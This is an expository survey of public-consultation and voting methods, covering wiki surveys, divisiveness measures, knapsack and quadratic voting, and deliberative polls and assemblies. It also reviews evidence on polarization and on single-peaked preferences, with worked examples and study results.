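A wiki survey is a questionnaire that respondents help to write. Salganik and Levy's version runs on a free website, All Our Ideas, where users had created about 5,000 surveys and collected 5 million responses by 2012. Each survey has one question. Respondents see two options, pick one or choose "I can't decide", and then get another pair, for as long as they like. They can also add an option, which later respondents see if the organiser approves it. New options start with no votes, so the site favours pairs that have had few votes. The probability of showing a pair with n votes is roughly proportional to 1/(n + 1), up to a cap.

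Salganik and Levy report two main deployments, in 2010 and early 2011. New York's Mayor's Office asked for ideas for the city's sustainability plan, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked what education most needed.

| | New York | OECD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Organiser's starting ideas | 25 | 60 |
| Ideas from respondents | 464 | 534 |
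| Of these, approved | 244 | 231 |
| Respondents' ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |

New York ended up with 269 ideas, which make 36,046 possible pairs, so it received fewer than one response per pair. Salganik and Levy use a statistical model to estimate the missing preferences. Let θ(j,k) be how much person j values idea k. The model assumes that j picks idea a over idea b with probability Φ(θ(j,a) − θ(j,b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two equally valued ideas each win half the time, and an idea valued one unit higher wins 84% of the time. The model also assumes that the values people place on any one idea follow a bell curve, which lets it use other people's answers to estimate how much someone values an idea they never saw. This assumption fits badly when an idea splits people into two camps.

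With J respondents and K ideas, the score of idea i is

s(i) = 100 × Σⱼ Σₖ Φ(θ(j,i) − θ(j,k)) / (J(K − 1)), summing over every respondent j and every idea k other than i.

An idea's score is the estimated chance, in percent, that it beats a randomly chosen rival for a randomly chosen respondent. Calculating this takes hours, so the website shows a simpler score, 100 × (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), for an idea with w wins and l losses. A new idea starts at 50, and one with 30 wins and 10 losses scores 74. The two scores had a correlation of about 0.95 in both deployments, although in the simpler one, someone who votes 100 times has 100 times as much influence as someone who votes once.

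The top idea in New York was to ban fracking, a method of drilling for gas and oil, in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. City staff said they would have written "protect the watershed" without mentioning fracking. Another popular idea was to connect ships in port to the electricity grid. Staff might not have given this priority because it fell between two policy areas.

The top-ten figures are less impressive than they look, because respondents supplied 91% of New York's ideas and 81% of the OECD's. By chance alone, they would have taken about nine and eight of the top ten places respectively. Their ideas scored lower on average than the organisers' but varied more, and there were far more of them, so the benefit was a longer and more varied list.

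The scores are also only relative. An idea can score 80 because the others in the survey are worse, and if participants add a dozen versions of an unpopular proposal, every idea that beats it scores higher. Organisers can reject duplicates, but this again gives them power over the list. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) points out that pairwise choices may not suit questions where people can support several options equally. Neither deployment used a random sample, so the usual limits of open participation apply.

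### Measuring what divides people

An item in the middle of a ranking may leave everyone lukewarm, or half the public may love it and half hate it. Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, propose a measure that separates these cases. To find the divisiveness of proposal i, take another proposal j and split the participants into those who prefer i to j and those who prefer j to i. Calculate i's score within each group and take the difference, then average over all the other proposals:

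D(i) = 1/(N − 1) × Σⱼ |S(i, among those preferring i to j) − S(i, among those preferring j to i)|

N is the number of proposals, and S can be any score, such as the percentage of contests won. Nobody has to state their age or party.

The team tried it before the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil, on websites listing 120 and 67 proposals from the candidates' programmes. The French site didn't show which candidate had made each proposal. Visitors approved or rejected proposals and then ranked those they had approved, which produced over a million pairwise preferences from fewer than 2,000 people. The most divisive proposal, an assembly to write a new constitution, ranked 11th in popularity. The second most divisive, not sending French soldiers to Ukraine, ranked 89th. Visitors to the French site leaned left and were mostly male and highly educated, so the proposals that divided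 them may not be the ones that divided France as a whole.

Divisiveness takes more data to measure than popularity. Reproducing the full French ranking with the same accuracy took about 300,000 preferences for divisiveness and 40,000 for popularity. A proposal's divisiveness also depends more than its popularity on which other proposals are on the list.

Pairwise vote totals are also not enough to measure divisiveness. Suppose that in one district all six rankings of coal, gas and wind are equally common, while in another half the residents rank coal first, gas second and wind third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both districts. But in the second, everyone ranks gas second, and coal and wind are each ranked first by half the residents and last by the other half. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, all three fuels have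 a divisiveness of 1.33 in the first district. In the second, coal and wind have 2 and gas has 0.

Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, prove that pairwise totals are not enough in general. An organiser also needs to know how often each option comes first among three. The easiest method for respondents is to choose between two options and then between the winner and a third. Ranking the options is more work for each respondent but needs fewer respondents, so it suits small, patient groups, while short chains of questions suit large online forums. Pairwise totals are enough if preferences are single-peaked on a known line. These results assume that people answer without error, but real respondents make mistakes.

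Organisers should report how many people are on each side as well as how divisive an option is. In one of Ouaguenouni and colleagues' examples, an option that 5% of people rank first and 95% rank last is as divisive as one that splits the population in half.

### Ten residents and one budget

Suppose the power district's council has $100,000 for energy projects. It asks ten residents to rate four projects from 1 to 5, and then gives them a knapsack ballot, on which they can choose any projects that together cost no more than $100,000.

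| Project | Cost | Rating from six residents | Rating from the other four | Average rating | Knapsack votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar roof for the school | $90,000 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Home insulation | $50,000 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Air monitors | $30,000 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Car charger | $20,000 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 6 |

The roof gets by far the highest ratings, and buying it leaves the council too little money for any other project. On the knapsack ballot, six residents choose the three cheaper projects over the roof, so the council buys those instead. The results differ even though nobody has changed their mind, because the residents first stated how much they liked each project, and then whether the roof was worth giving up the other three.

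Dividing each project's average rating by its cost also puts the roof last, but this assumes that a rating point stands for a fixed amount of value. The knapsack ballots don't show that all ten residents love the roof. If its price fell to $60,000, the council couldn't tell from the ballots who would choose it.

### Knapsack ballots in real elections

Boston used a knapsack ballot for an official vote in 2016. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) describes the voting screen, which has a bar showing how much of the budget the voter has used. Gelauff and Goel's data cover 124 official ballots on Stanford's participatory budgeting website, of which 32 were knapsack, 79 approval and 13 ranking.

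The study's best evidence on cost comes from 17 elections in which the same people filled in both an approval and a knapsack ballot. On average, the projects people chose were significantly more expensive under approval in 13 elections and significantly cheaper in two. The average difference was about 4% of the budget. The cost of each person's most expensive choice didn't differ consistently between the ballots, which suggests that people pick a favourite first and then spend the remaining money on cheap projects. In 16 of the 17 elections, the knapsack ballot came second and didn't count, so voters may have taken it less seriously.

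Some of this effect comes from the arithmetic of the budget limit. When Gelauff and Goel derived both kinds of ballot from the same rankings, the limit still usually led to cheaper choices, although nobody had seen a budget bar. Rankings can also replace knapsack ballots on paper, where voters can't easily keep a running total. Staff go down each person's list and add every project that still fits the budget. The result is close to what people choose online, but not identical.

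Voters took longer in knapsack elections than in approval elections, and slightly more of them gave up. But where the website randomly assigned voters an extra ballot, fewer abandoned the knapsack version than the ranking version, so it remains unclear whether the knapsack format discourages voters. A bigger concern is that funding projects in order of votes can leave a large minority with nothing. The Method of Equal Shares, described in a later section, tries to prevent this.

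### Quadratic voting

Knapsack ballots need prices, but questions about abortion or gun control don't have any. Quadratic voting creates artificial prices by giving each person a budget of, say, 100 credits to spend on votes for or against a list of proposals. Casting v votes on one proposal uses v² credits, so someone can cast ten votes on one proposal or five votes on each of four.

The squared price encourages people to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose each vote on proposal k is worth u(k) to someone, and they cast v(k) votes on it. If their budget limits Σ v(k)², they get the most value by making v(k) proportional to u(k), because each extra vote on a proposal costs more than the last. If every vote cost one credit, they would get the most value by spending everything on their top proposal. In preliminary results from the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), a university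 research group, neither a fixed budget with constant prices nor squared prices without a budget did significantly better than ratings.

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether quadratic votes show what people care about enough to act on. They randomly assigned 3,551 American adults to express their views on ten policies using ratings, ratings plus a question on personal importance, or quadratic voting. Participants then decided how much of a possible $100 prize to donate to campaign groups on gun control or immigration. Ratings predicted donations reasonably well, and quadratic votes predicted them better. In a follow-up four months later, which included writing to senators, the link with behaviour was at least twice as strong for quadratic voting as for ratings on all four measures, though the smaller sample made these estimates less certain.

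The improvement came largely from distinguishing between people who gave the same extreme rating. For example, almost everyone strongly supported equal pay on the rating scale, but women tended to spend more credits on it than men.

Quadratic voting also had drawbacks. Participants had to watch a 90-second video, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other formats. A tight budget of credits may force people to cut votes almost at random. Because everyone gets the same number of credits, the method can't measure whether one person cares more about politics overall than another. Asking about importance is simpler, but its advantage over plain ratings was smaller and not statistically clear.

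An earlier experiment in *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) found similar completion rates for quadratic voting (65%) and seven-point ratings (68%). Quadratic voters took about 30 seconds longer and revised their answers five times on average instead of once, which suggests that they weighed the proposals against one another. They also gave far fewer extreme answers, but this is weak evidence that their opinions were moderate, because 100 credits spread evenly over ten proposals allow only about three votes on each.

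Better measurement of preferences may not change decisions. In a pilot in Brisbane, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave city councillors summaries of residents' views based on either ratings or quadratic voting (*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*). The councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely in both groups. But with about 25 councillors, the pilot could have detected only a large difference.

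## Running the discussion and measuring its effect on division

Most organisers who want people to discuss a question and reconsider their first answers use a deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly. The two differ most in how they end. Participants in a deliberative poll each give their own opinion privately, while members of an assembly have to produce recommendations that most of them support.

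### Two procedures

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps of a deliberative poll, and DemocracyNext's *During the assembly* describes the steps of an assembly.

| Step | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before meeting | Participants answer a survey, then get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal | Members get the question, an information kit and the agenda |
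| Opening | Organisers assign people to small groups at random | A senior official promises to act on the result; members agree on working rules and on criteria for judging solutions |
| Learning | Small groups write questions for panels of experts who disagree | Members question experts and can ask for more speakers |
| Discussion | Small groups go through the arguments without voting | Members weigh the options and look for common ground |
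| Result | Everyone answers the same survey again in private | Members draft recommendations, revise them several times and vote on each one |

Participants in a deliberative poll answer the first survey before they see any briefing material, so the change between the two surveys includes the effect of the briefing. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without taking part, so that researchers can separate the effect of the event from the effect of news in the same weeks. Each small group writes questions for the experts, which gives its members a shared task that doesn't require them to agree about the policy.

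An assembly needs agreement, and its early steps prepare for that. Choosing criteria gives members practice at deciding together before they reach the contested question, and they can return to the criteria when they get stuck. They show their draft to the authority, which can point out what is unclear, but the members decide the final wording. DemocracyNext advises including a recommendation in the final report only if 75% to 80% of members support it. With 40 members and a 75% threshold, eleven people can keep out a proposal that a deliberative poll would report as having 72.5% support.

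### Length, group size and experts

A deliberative poll usually lasts a long weekend. For assemblies, DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days and says many local issues benefit from six to ten. National assemblies have tended to take 15 to 25 days. Extra days let members hear more witnesses and revise their drafts, but probably also put some people off volunteering.

Local assemblies typically have 25 to 40 members and national ones 100 or more, so most discussion happens in small groups. In a 90-minute session, each person can speak for about seven minutes in a group of 13, or 15 minutes in a group of six. But smaller groups contain fewer views. If 10% of participants hold some opinion, about a quarter of random groups of 13 will include nobody who holds it, as will more than half of groups of six.

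Moderators can partly make up for this by raising arguments from the briefing that nobody in the group has mentioned. Organizers of deliberative polls train them to do this without hinting at their own views. After one such poll, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, although people may not notice subtle steering.

Whoever picks the experts has more scope to influence the result than any moderator. In a deliberative poll, an advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing. In an assembly, the organisers appoint a panel of specialists with differing perspectives to gather the evidence. Both arrangements can carefully balance the positions the organisers already know about, but they may miss others. In the power district, an economist and an engineer could debate coal against wind without mentioning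 the pipeline. It helps if members can call their own witnesses.

Fishkin and colleagues point to experiments that tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. These results suggest that posting the briefing to everyone, though much cheaper, would have little effect on their opinions.

### Three measures of division

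Researchers can measure division as the distance between the average opinions of two groups, as the spread of everyone's opinions, or as dislike between the groups. A discussion can reduce division by one measure but not by another. Suppose three ratepayers rate the wind farm 1, 3 and 5 out of 10, and three farmers rate it 6, 8 and 10. The group means are 5 points apart, and the standard deviation of the six ratings, a common measure of spread, is 3.0. If discussion brings every ratepayer to 3 and every farmer to 8, the standard deviation falls to 2.5, but the means are still 5 points apart and no ratings fall between them any more.

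To measure affective polarization, researchers ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They then subtract each person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. This difference shrinks when people warm to the other party, but also when they merely become disappointed with their own, so it helps to look at each rating separately.

### America in One Room

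The best-known test of whether deliberation reduces division took place in Dallas in September 2019. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its national survey panel, and 523 of them completed the event. Another 844 people from the same panel formed the control group. From Thursday to Sunday, the participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before the event and again at the end.

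Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other. Most members of each party who took a position were also on the same side of the scale as those at their party's extreme. The table gives average ratings for six of them, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures.

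| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.1, 4.7 | 3.8, 2.3 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US as children | 8.7, 9.3 | 4.6, 6.1 | 4.1, 3.1 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3, 6.3 | 3.3, 2.6 | 5.1, 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8, 3.5 | 2.7, 1.4 | 4.1, 2.2 |
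| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2, 8.6 | 4.2, 6.2 | 2.9, 2.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 | 4.6, 5.0 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the result was significant on 20 after allowing for small changes in the control group. These counts include the trade agreement, where the gap didn't shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. Some changes within a party were very large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62% to 21%.

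The gap sometimes narrowed because both parties moved in the same direction, one further than the other. Both became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, with Republicans moving further. Both also became less supportive of the minimum wage, and Democrats' support fell more. Over the weekend, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals. Fishkin and colleagues had expected the largest effect on issues where people had previously heard only their own side's arguments, but the gaps on those issues also had more room to shrink.

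Participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. The direction alone shows little, because somebody at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards. But the same is true of the control group, and the participants moved significantly more than the control group on every proposal.

Democrats and Republicans also felt more warmly towards each other afterwards. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 degrees, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, these ratings changed by less than one degree. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other fell from 52 to 41 among Democrats and from 47 to 31 among Republicans, nearly all of it because they felt more warmly towards their opponents. The people with the most extreme policy views generally warmed the most, although the largest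 rise, from 5 to 29 degrees, was in a group of only ten Republicans.

Fishkin and colleagues explain the change in feelings with the contact hypothesis, an old idea in social psychology that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice, especially when they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of an institution. The weekend met all four conditions. But 33 to 35 degrees is still cold, and participants gave these ratings at the end of three days together, when their feelings were probably warmest.

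### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again for *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). During the weekend, participants had moved left on average in four of the five policy areas and right on the economy. By July 2020 they had moved much of the way back, and there was no clear long-term effect compared with the control group.

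In October 2020, however, Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in voting intentions was 28.2 percentage points among the participants and 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening". Participants were following the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress.

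The 24-point difference probably overstates the weekend's effect on votes. Fishkin and colleagues built a statistical model of the control group's votes, using people's party, policy views and opinions of both candidates in 2019. The model predicted most participants' votes well, and clearly underestimated support for Biden only among those who had started slightly left of centre. So the weekend probably changed some votes, but part of the difference may have come from who was already in each group.

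A later deliberative poll on electoral reform found that some changes last for a few months. Republican support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30% to 48% during the event, then fell to 38% three months later. I expect the effects of most deliberative polls to fade similarly, since participants go back to the same friends and news sources. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this fading matters little for a consultation, where the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. It is a bigger problem if the aim is for a weekend of discussion to leave the public less divided. The 2024 analysis concentrates on policy views and voting, so it doesn't show whether the warmer feelings towards the other party lasted.

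The participants had also agreed to give up a weekend for politics, whereas the control group only had to fill in questionnaires. At the start, the two groups were about equally likely to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons, and they answered most political knowledge questions similarly. This makes it less likely that the participants were unusually open-minded. But people who would refuse to attend might still react differently to deliberation, and no deliberative poll can measure their reactions.

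### Why discussion can make groups more extreme

The America in One Room results are surprising because, after a discussion, groups tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization, where "polarization" means movement within one group, not the distance between two parties. One reason it happens is that a group that leans towards coal, for example, will produce more arguments for coal, so its members hear a one-sided selection. Another is that people want to be well regarded, so they adjust their position once they see where the others stand.

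In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues tested this in Colorado. They formed small groups of residents in liberal Boulder and in conservative Colorado Springs, and asked each group to try to reach a consensus on climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups moved left, the Colorado Springs groups moved right, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for the same pattern in 21 deliberative polls, 11 of them in the United States. The polls included 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group's opinions on each issue separately gives 2,601 cases. The team put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three quantities for each case, where m is the group's mean opinion, s is its standard deviation, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after:

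- Homogenization, s₁ − s₂, is positive if members' opinions became more alike.
- Polarization, (m₂ − m₁) × S, is positive if the mean moved towards the nearer end of the scale. S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below.
- Domination, (m₂ − m₁) × R, is positive if the group moved in the direction of its socially advantaged members. R is 1 if those members' average started above the group's and −1 if it started below.

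"Advantaged" meant male, better educated than the median participant, richer than the median, or all three at once.

| | Share of cases where it occurred | Average size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If discussion routinely distorted opinion in these ways, the shares would be far above 50%. Only homogenization was more common than its opposite, and the homogenization was slight. On average, groups moved a little towards the centre and slightly away from the views of their advantaged members. Although these averages are near zero, opinions still changed. The average net change was 0.092, several times larger than any average in the table.

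These averages hide a lot of variation. In 45% of cases, the group became more extreme. A deliberative poll averages over many groups, so movements in opposite directions largely cancel out, but an organiser who runs a single small group can't rely on this. The domination measure also concerns where opinions end up, so it would miss a meeting where a few men did most of the talking but persuaded nobody. Luskin and colleagues cite earlier research on speaking time by Alice Siu, who found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same amount of time.

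Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, co-wrote this study and both studies of America in One Room. The control group and the published formulas make the results easier to check, but I would give more weight to a replication by people with no stake in the method.

### Which features make the difference

Luskin and colleagues think several features of deliberative polls prevent the effects Sunstein describes. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, so they have less reason to give way. They don't vote or announce their final opinions during the event, so nobody knows which side is winning. Organisers recruit a random sample and assign people to groups at random, which makes one-sided groups less likely. The balanced briefing supplies arguments that a group might not think of by itself.

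These explanations are plausible, but the 21 polls can't test them because all the polls had the same basic design. The Colorado groups differed from the polls in several ways at once: their members were like-minded, they were seeking consensus, and they had no comparable programme of briefings and expert panels.

In an experiment in Finland, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues put people who already agreed about immigration in the same groups, but gave them moderators and background information. The participants' opinions didn't become more extreme, and those who had wanted tighter limits became more permissive. So a like-minded group doesn't have to polarize if somebody manages the discussion well.

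The reassuring results for deliberative polls may not apply to citizens' assemblies. An assembly has to look for broad agreement, and DemocracyNext considers a show of hands good enough for the final vote. Both create the kind of pressure that Luskin and colleagues say deliberative polls avoid. An assembly has to make a decision, but it could easily use a secret ballot, and I see little reason not to.

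### Grouping people by how they vote

With random assignment, people who have unusual interests may never be placed with anyone who shares them. Kultur Komitee, a citizens' committee that distributes arts funding in the Swiss city of Winterthur, tried both like-minded and mixed groups in 2024. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes how the committee formed these groups.

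The committee had 37 members chosen by lottery, of whom 35 came to the final meeting. They had already voted online on 56 projects, approving as many as they liked. Software condensed each member's votes into two coordinates, x and y, so that people who had voted alike appeared close together on a map. It then calculated each person's direction from the centre of the map:

θ = arctan((y − ȳ)/(x − x̄)),

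where x̄ and ȳ are the average coordinates. Finally, it cut the map into six slices, like a pizza, and adjusted the angles until each slice held about the same number of people. Members could see at a glance how the method worked, and nobody had to guess their interests from their age or sex. But the method ignores distance from the centre, so two people near the middle with similar votes can end up in opposite slices.

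Each slice formed a group for the first round, and the organisers mixed the groups for the second. In both rounds, every group ranked its five favourite projects, giving five points to the first, four to the second, and so on down to one. The points from both rounds determined how to spend half the budget, about 190,000 Swiss francs.

| | Like-minded groups | Mixed groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found it easy to reach a decision | 83% | 65% |
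| Said decisions reflected their preferences | 76% | 55% |
| Points followed the earlier online votes | Not significantly | Significantly |
| Projects funded mainly because of this round | 7 | 3 |

The like-minded groups were meant to rescue projects that the online vote would have left out, and they rescued more of them than the mixed groups did. Members of the mixed groups more often settled disagreements by voting with sticky notes, which probably explains why their choices resembled the earlier vote. A meeting that mostly reproduces an earlier vote adds little to the decision. However, the like-minded round always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference in how easy people found the two rounds. Yang and Bachmann also didn't measure whether opinions became more extreme, which is the main risk of putting like-minded people together.

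vTaiwan, a group that has run public consultations in Taiwan since 2014, used people's votes to choose what to discuss. In December 2024, 104 people voted online on statements about regulating AI. Software found five opinion groups, and the organisers took the five statements that divided them most to a workshop in Taipei. There, 44 people who had signed up themselves voted on each statement, heard from people with different opinions, and voted again.

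Fifty-three percent of participants changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and the standard deviation fell by a quarter. Thirty percent changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and the standard deviation fell by only 5%. The average answer on whether governments should stop AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69, on a scale from −2 to 2. There was no control group, and the organisers displayed the votes on a screen as they came in. Some people may have moved towards the majority simply because they could see it, as Yang and Bachmann acknowledge.

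### Automated moderators

Trained moderators are expensive, which limits how many people can deliberate at once. Stanford University's online deliberation platform replaces them with software that runs small video meetings, manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who have been quiet to speak. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, explores whether automation could bring some of the benefits of deliberation to the wider public.

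Language models can also contribute to what a group talks about. In *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AI facilitators in online chats about Dutch climate policy. One summarised the discussion and suggested compromises. The other checked the chat against profiles based on a survey of more than 12,000 people, picked a missing viewpoint, and raised objections from that viewpoint with supporting evidence. Participants chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes, pausing every few minutes for a message from the AI.

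Fewer people moved further in the direction their group already leaned when the facilitator raised missing views than when it summarised the discussion. Most of the difference came from people keeping their original opinion, and moving the other way was no more common. The result fits Sunstein's explanation, since a summary of a one-sided discussion repeats the same one-sided arguments. But the pilot involved only 16 students, and no session ran without a facilitator, so Xia and colleagues can't tell whether raising missing views reduced polarization or summarising increased it.

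## Testing whether discussion gave preferences a shared structure

Discussion can make a disagreement easier to settle even if it doesn't bring people closer together. Miller argued for discussion before voting on the grounds that it leads people to see the options along one line. Their preferences are then single-peaked, and majority voting has a stable winner. Almost no large group fits one line perfectly, so testing this idea requires measuring how close a group comes.

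### Proximity to single-peakedness

The usual measure, which the political scientist Richard Niemi proposed in 1969, is the largest share of a group whose rankings fit the same line:

S = m/n

Here n is the number of people, and m is the size of the largest subgroup whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same order of the options. To find m, a researcher tries every possible order, counts the people whose rankings fit it, and keeps the highest count.

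Suppose nine residents of the power district rank coal (x), gas (y) and wind (z). Three ratepayers rank them xyz, three neighbours yzx and three farmers zxy. The line x–y–z fits everyone but the farmers, who rank its middle option, gas, last. No other line does better, so S is 6/9, and the majority's preferences form a cycle. Two of the farmers then come to prefer gas to coal and switch to zyx. The line now fits eight people, so S rises to 8/9. Gas becomes a stable winner, beating coal by five votes to four and wind by six to three. Each fuel is still the first choice of three residents, so the group agrees no more than before on which fuel is best.

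S cannot fall to zero. With k options there are k! possible lines, and any ranking without ties fits 2^(k−1) of them. The average line therefore fits a share 2^(k−1)/k! of the people, and the best line fits at least that share. This lower bound is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five, so the nine residents started at the lowest possible score.

A high S makes a cycle unlikely but doesn't exclude it. If 49% of people rank the fuels xyz, 49% yzx and 2% zxy, S is 0.98, but majorities still prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Such finely balanced cases are rare. When List and colleagues generated a million random profiles with three options, a Condorcet winner became more common as S rose.

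### Thirteen issues in nine deliberative polls

List and colleagues then compared S before and after nine deliberative polls, which covered thirteen issues in all. Participants had ranked three to five options on each issue. Electricity companies in Texas commissioned six of the polls. The other three dealt with Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut: how much service its airport should offer, and whether its towns should share some property-tax revenue. List and colleagues sorted the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention each had already received.

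| Salience | Issues | Mean S before | Mean change | Mean change, adjusted for number of options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 | +0.212 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 | +0.149 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 | −0.014 |

The mean rise was 0.101 over all thirteen issues and 0.134 over the ten of low or moderate salience. The adjusted figures replace S with (S − minimum)/(1 − minimum), because the high-salience issues all had three options, which left less room for S to grow. The pattern remains after this adjustment.

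One explanation is that public debate had already given the salient issues a structure. In Australia, however, S fell from 0.83 to 0.78. Before the weekend, the best line put a directly elected president between the Queen and a president appointed by parliament. Afterwards, it put the appointed president in the middle. Many less informed participants still fitted only the old line, which lowered S on the new one. Among the better informed, S rose from 0.79 to 0.88.

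On the ten issues with enough factual questions, S also rose more among participants who ended the weekend knowing more (0.147 on average) than among the rest (0.052).

People's first choices did not generally converge. List and colleagues measured agreement on first choices with an index that squares each option's share of first choices and adds the squares. The index is 1 if everyone has the same favourite, and 1/3 for the nine residents both before and after the farmers' switch. In the polls it fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues.

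However, all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, so the weekends didn't remove any cycles, though they may have made future ones less likely. The weekends also changed which option won on eight issues.

S can also rise simply because more people have formed an opinion, since it divides by all participants, including those with no clear ranking. Forming an opinion is a real benefit of discussion, but it is different from coming to see a question as other people do. In one Texas poll, only 149 of the 232 participants had a recorded first choice among four energy policies before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards. If nobody without a first choice fitted the line, the share who fitted it among those with a first choice fell from 63% to 58%. The same correction cuts the mean rise in S over the thirteen issues to about 0.05, though the largest rise,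 on revenue sharing in New Haven, shrinks only from 0.29 to 0.25.

### The order of topics in New Haven

The New Haven poll also contained an experiment, which Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*. In March 2002, 132 residents of the region met in 16 small groups. Eight groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, while the other eight discussed them in the reverse order. Everyone discussed both topics again on Sunday. Participants ranked the options in a telephone interview before the event, then again after the first session and at the end.

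| Topic and order | S before | S after first session | S at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue sharing, discussed first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Revenue sharing, discussed second | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Airport, discussed first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Airport, discussed second | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

On revenue sharing, S rose by 0.31 in the groups that had just discussed it and by 0.07 in those that had discussed the airport. When the airport groups then discussed revenue sharing, their S rose by 0.21, while that of the other groups barely changed. All the groups had received the same briefing papers and had the same weeks to talk to friends and family, so the sessions must account for most of the rise. Each session combined a small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

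The airport scores show no such pattern. In the previous year, the region's main newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion and seven on revenue sharing, so participants had probably made up their minds about the airport long before the discussion. Farrar and colleagues think this difference in salience is the most important reason the results differed between the two issues.

The wording of the options probably helped as well. Participants could choose no revenue sharing, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, or compulsory sharing. These options already form a line, so the residents only had to notice it. The Texas energy policies had no obvious order. After the correction for missing first choices, the share of people fitting the best line still rose by about 0.1 in two of the six Texas polls, but it fell slightly in the other four. There is therefore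 much weaker evidence that people can work out a line for themselves than that they can recognize one already present in the options.

### Three steps to meta-agreement

List and colleagues think discussion has this effect at least partly by producing meta-agreement, in three steps:

1. People settle on one dimension for judging the options. In the power district, this could be the trade-off between cost and clean air.
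2. They place the options in the same order on it: coal, gas, wind.
3. Each person picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

The larger rise among better-informed participants suggests that they weren't just copying politicians' rankings. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who learns many facts about a policy may also learn which politicians support it.

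In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) accept that the three steps would produce single-peaked preferences, but argue that the steps require far more than they seem to. If the first step were agreement on a single value, such as clean air, residents who also agreed on which fuels are cleanest would all rank the fuels identically. For them to keep disagreeing, there must be two opposed values, and an option that does better on one must always do worse on the other. If gas became more expensive than wind while remaining dirtier, cost and cleanliness would put the fuels in different orders, and the residents would no longer share a single line.

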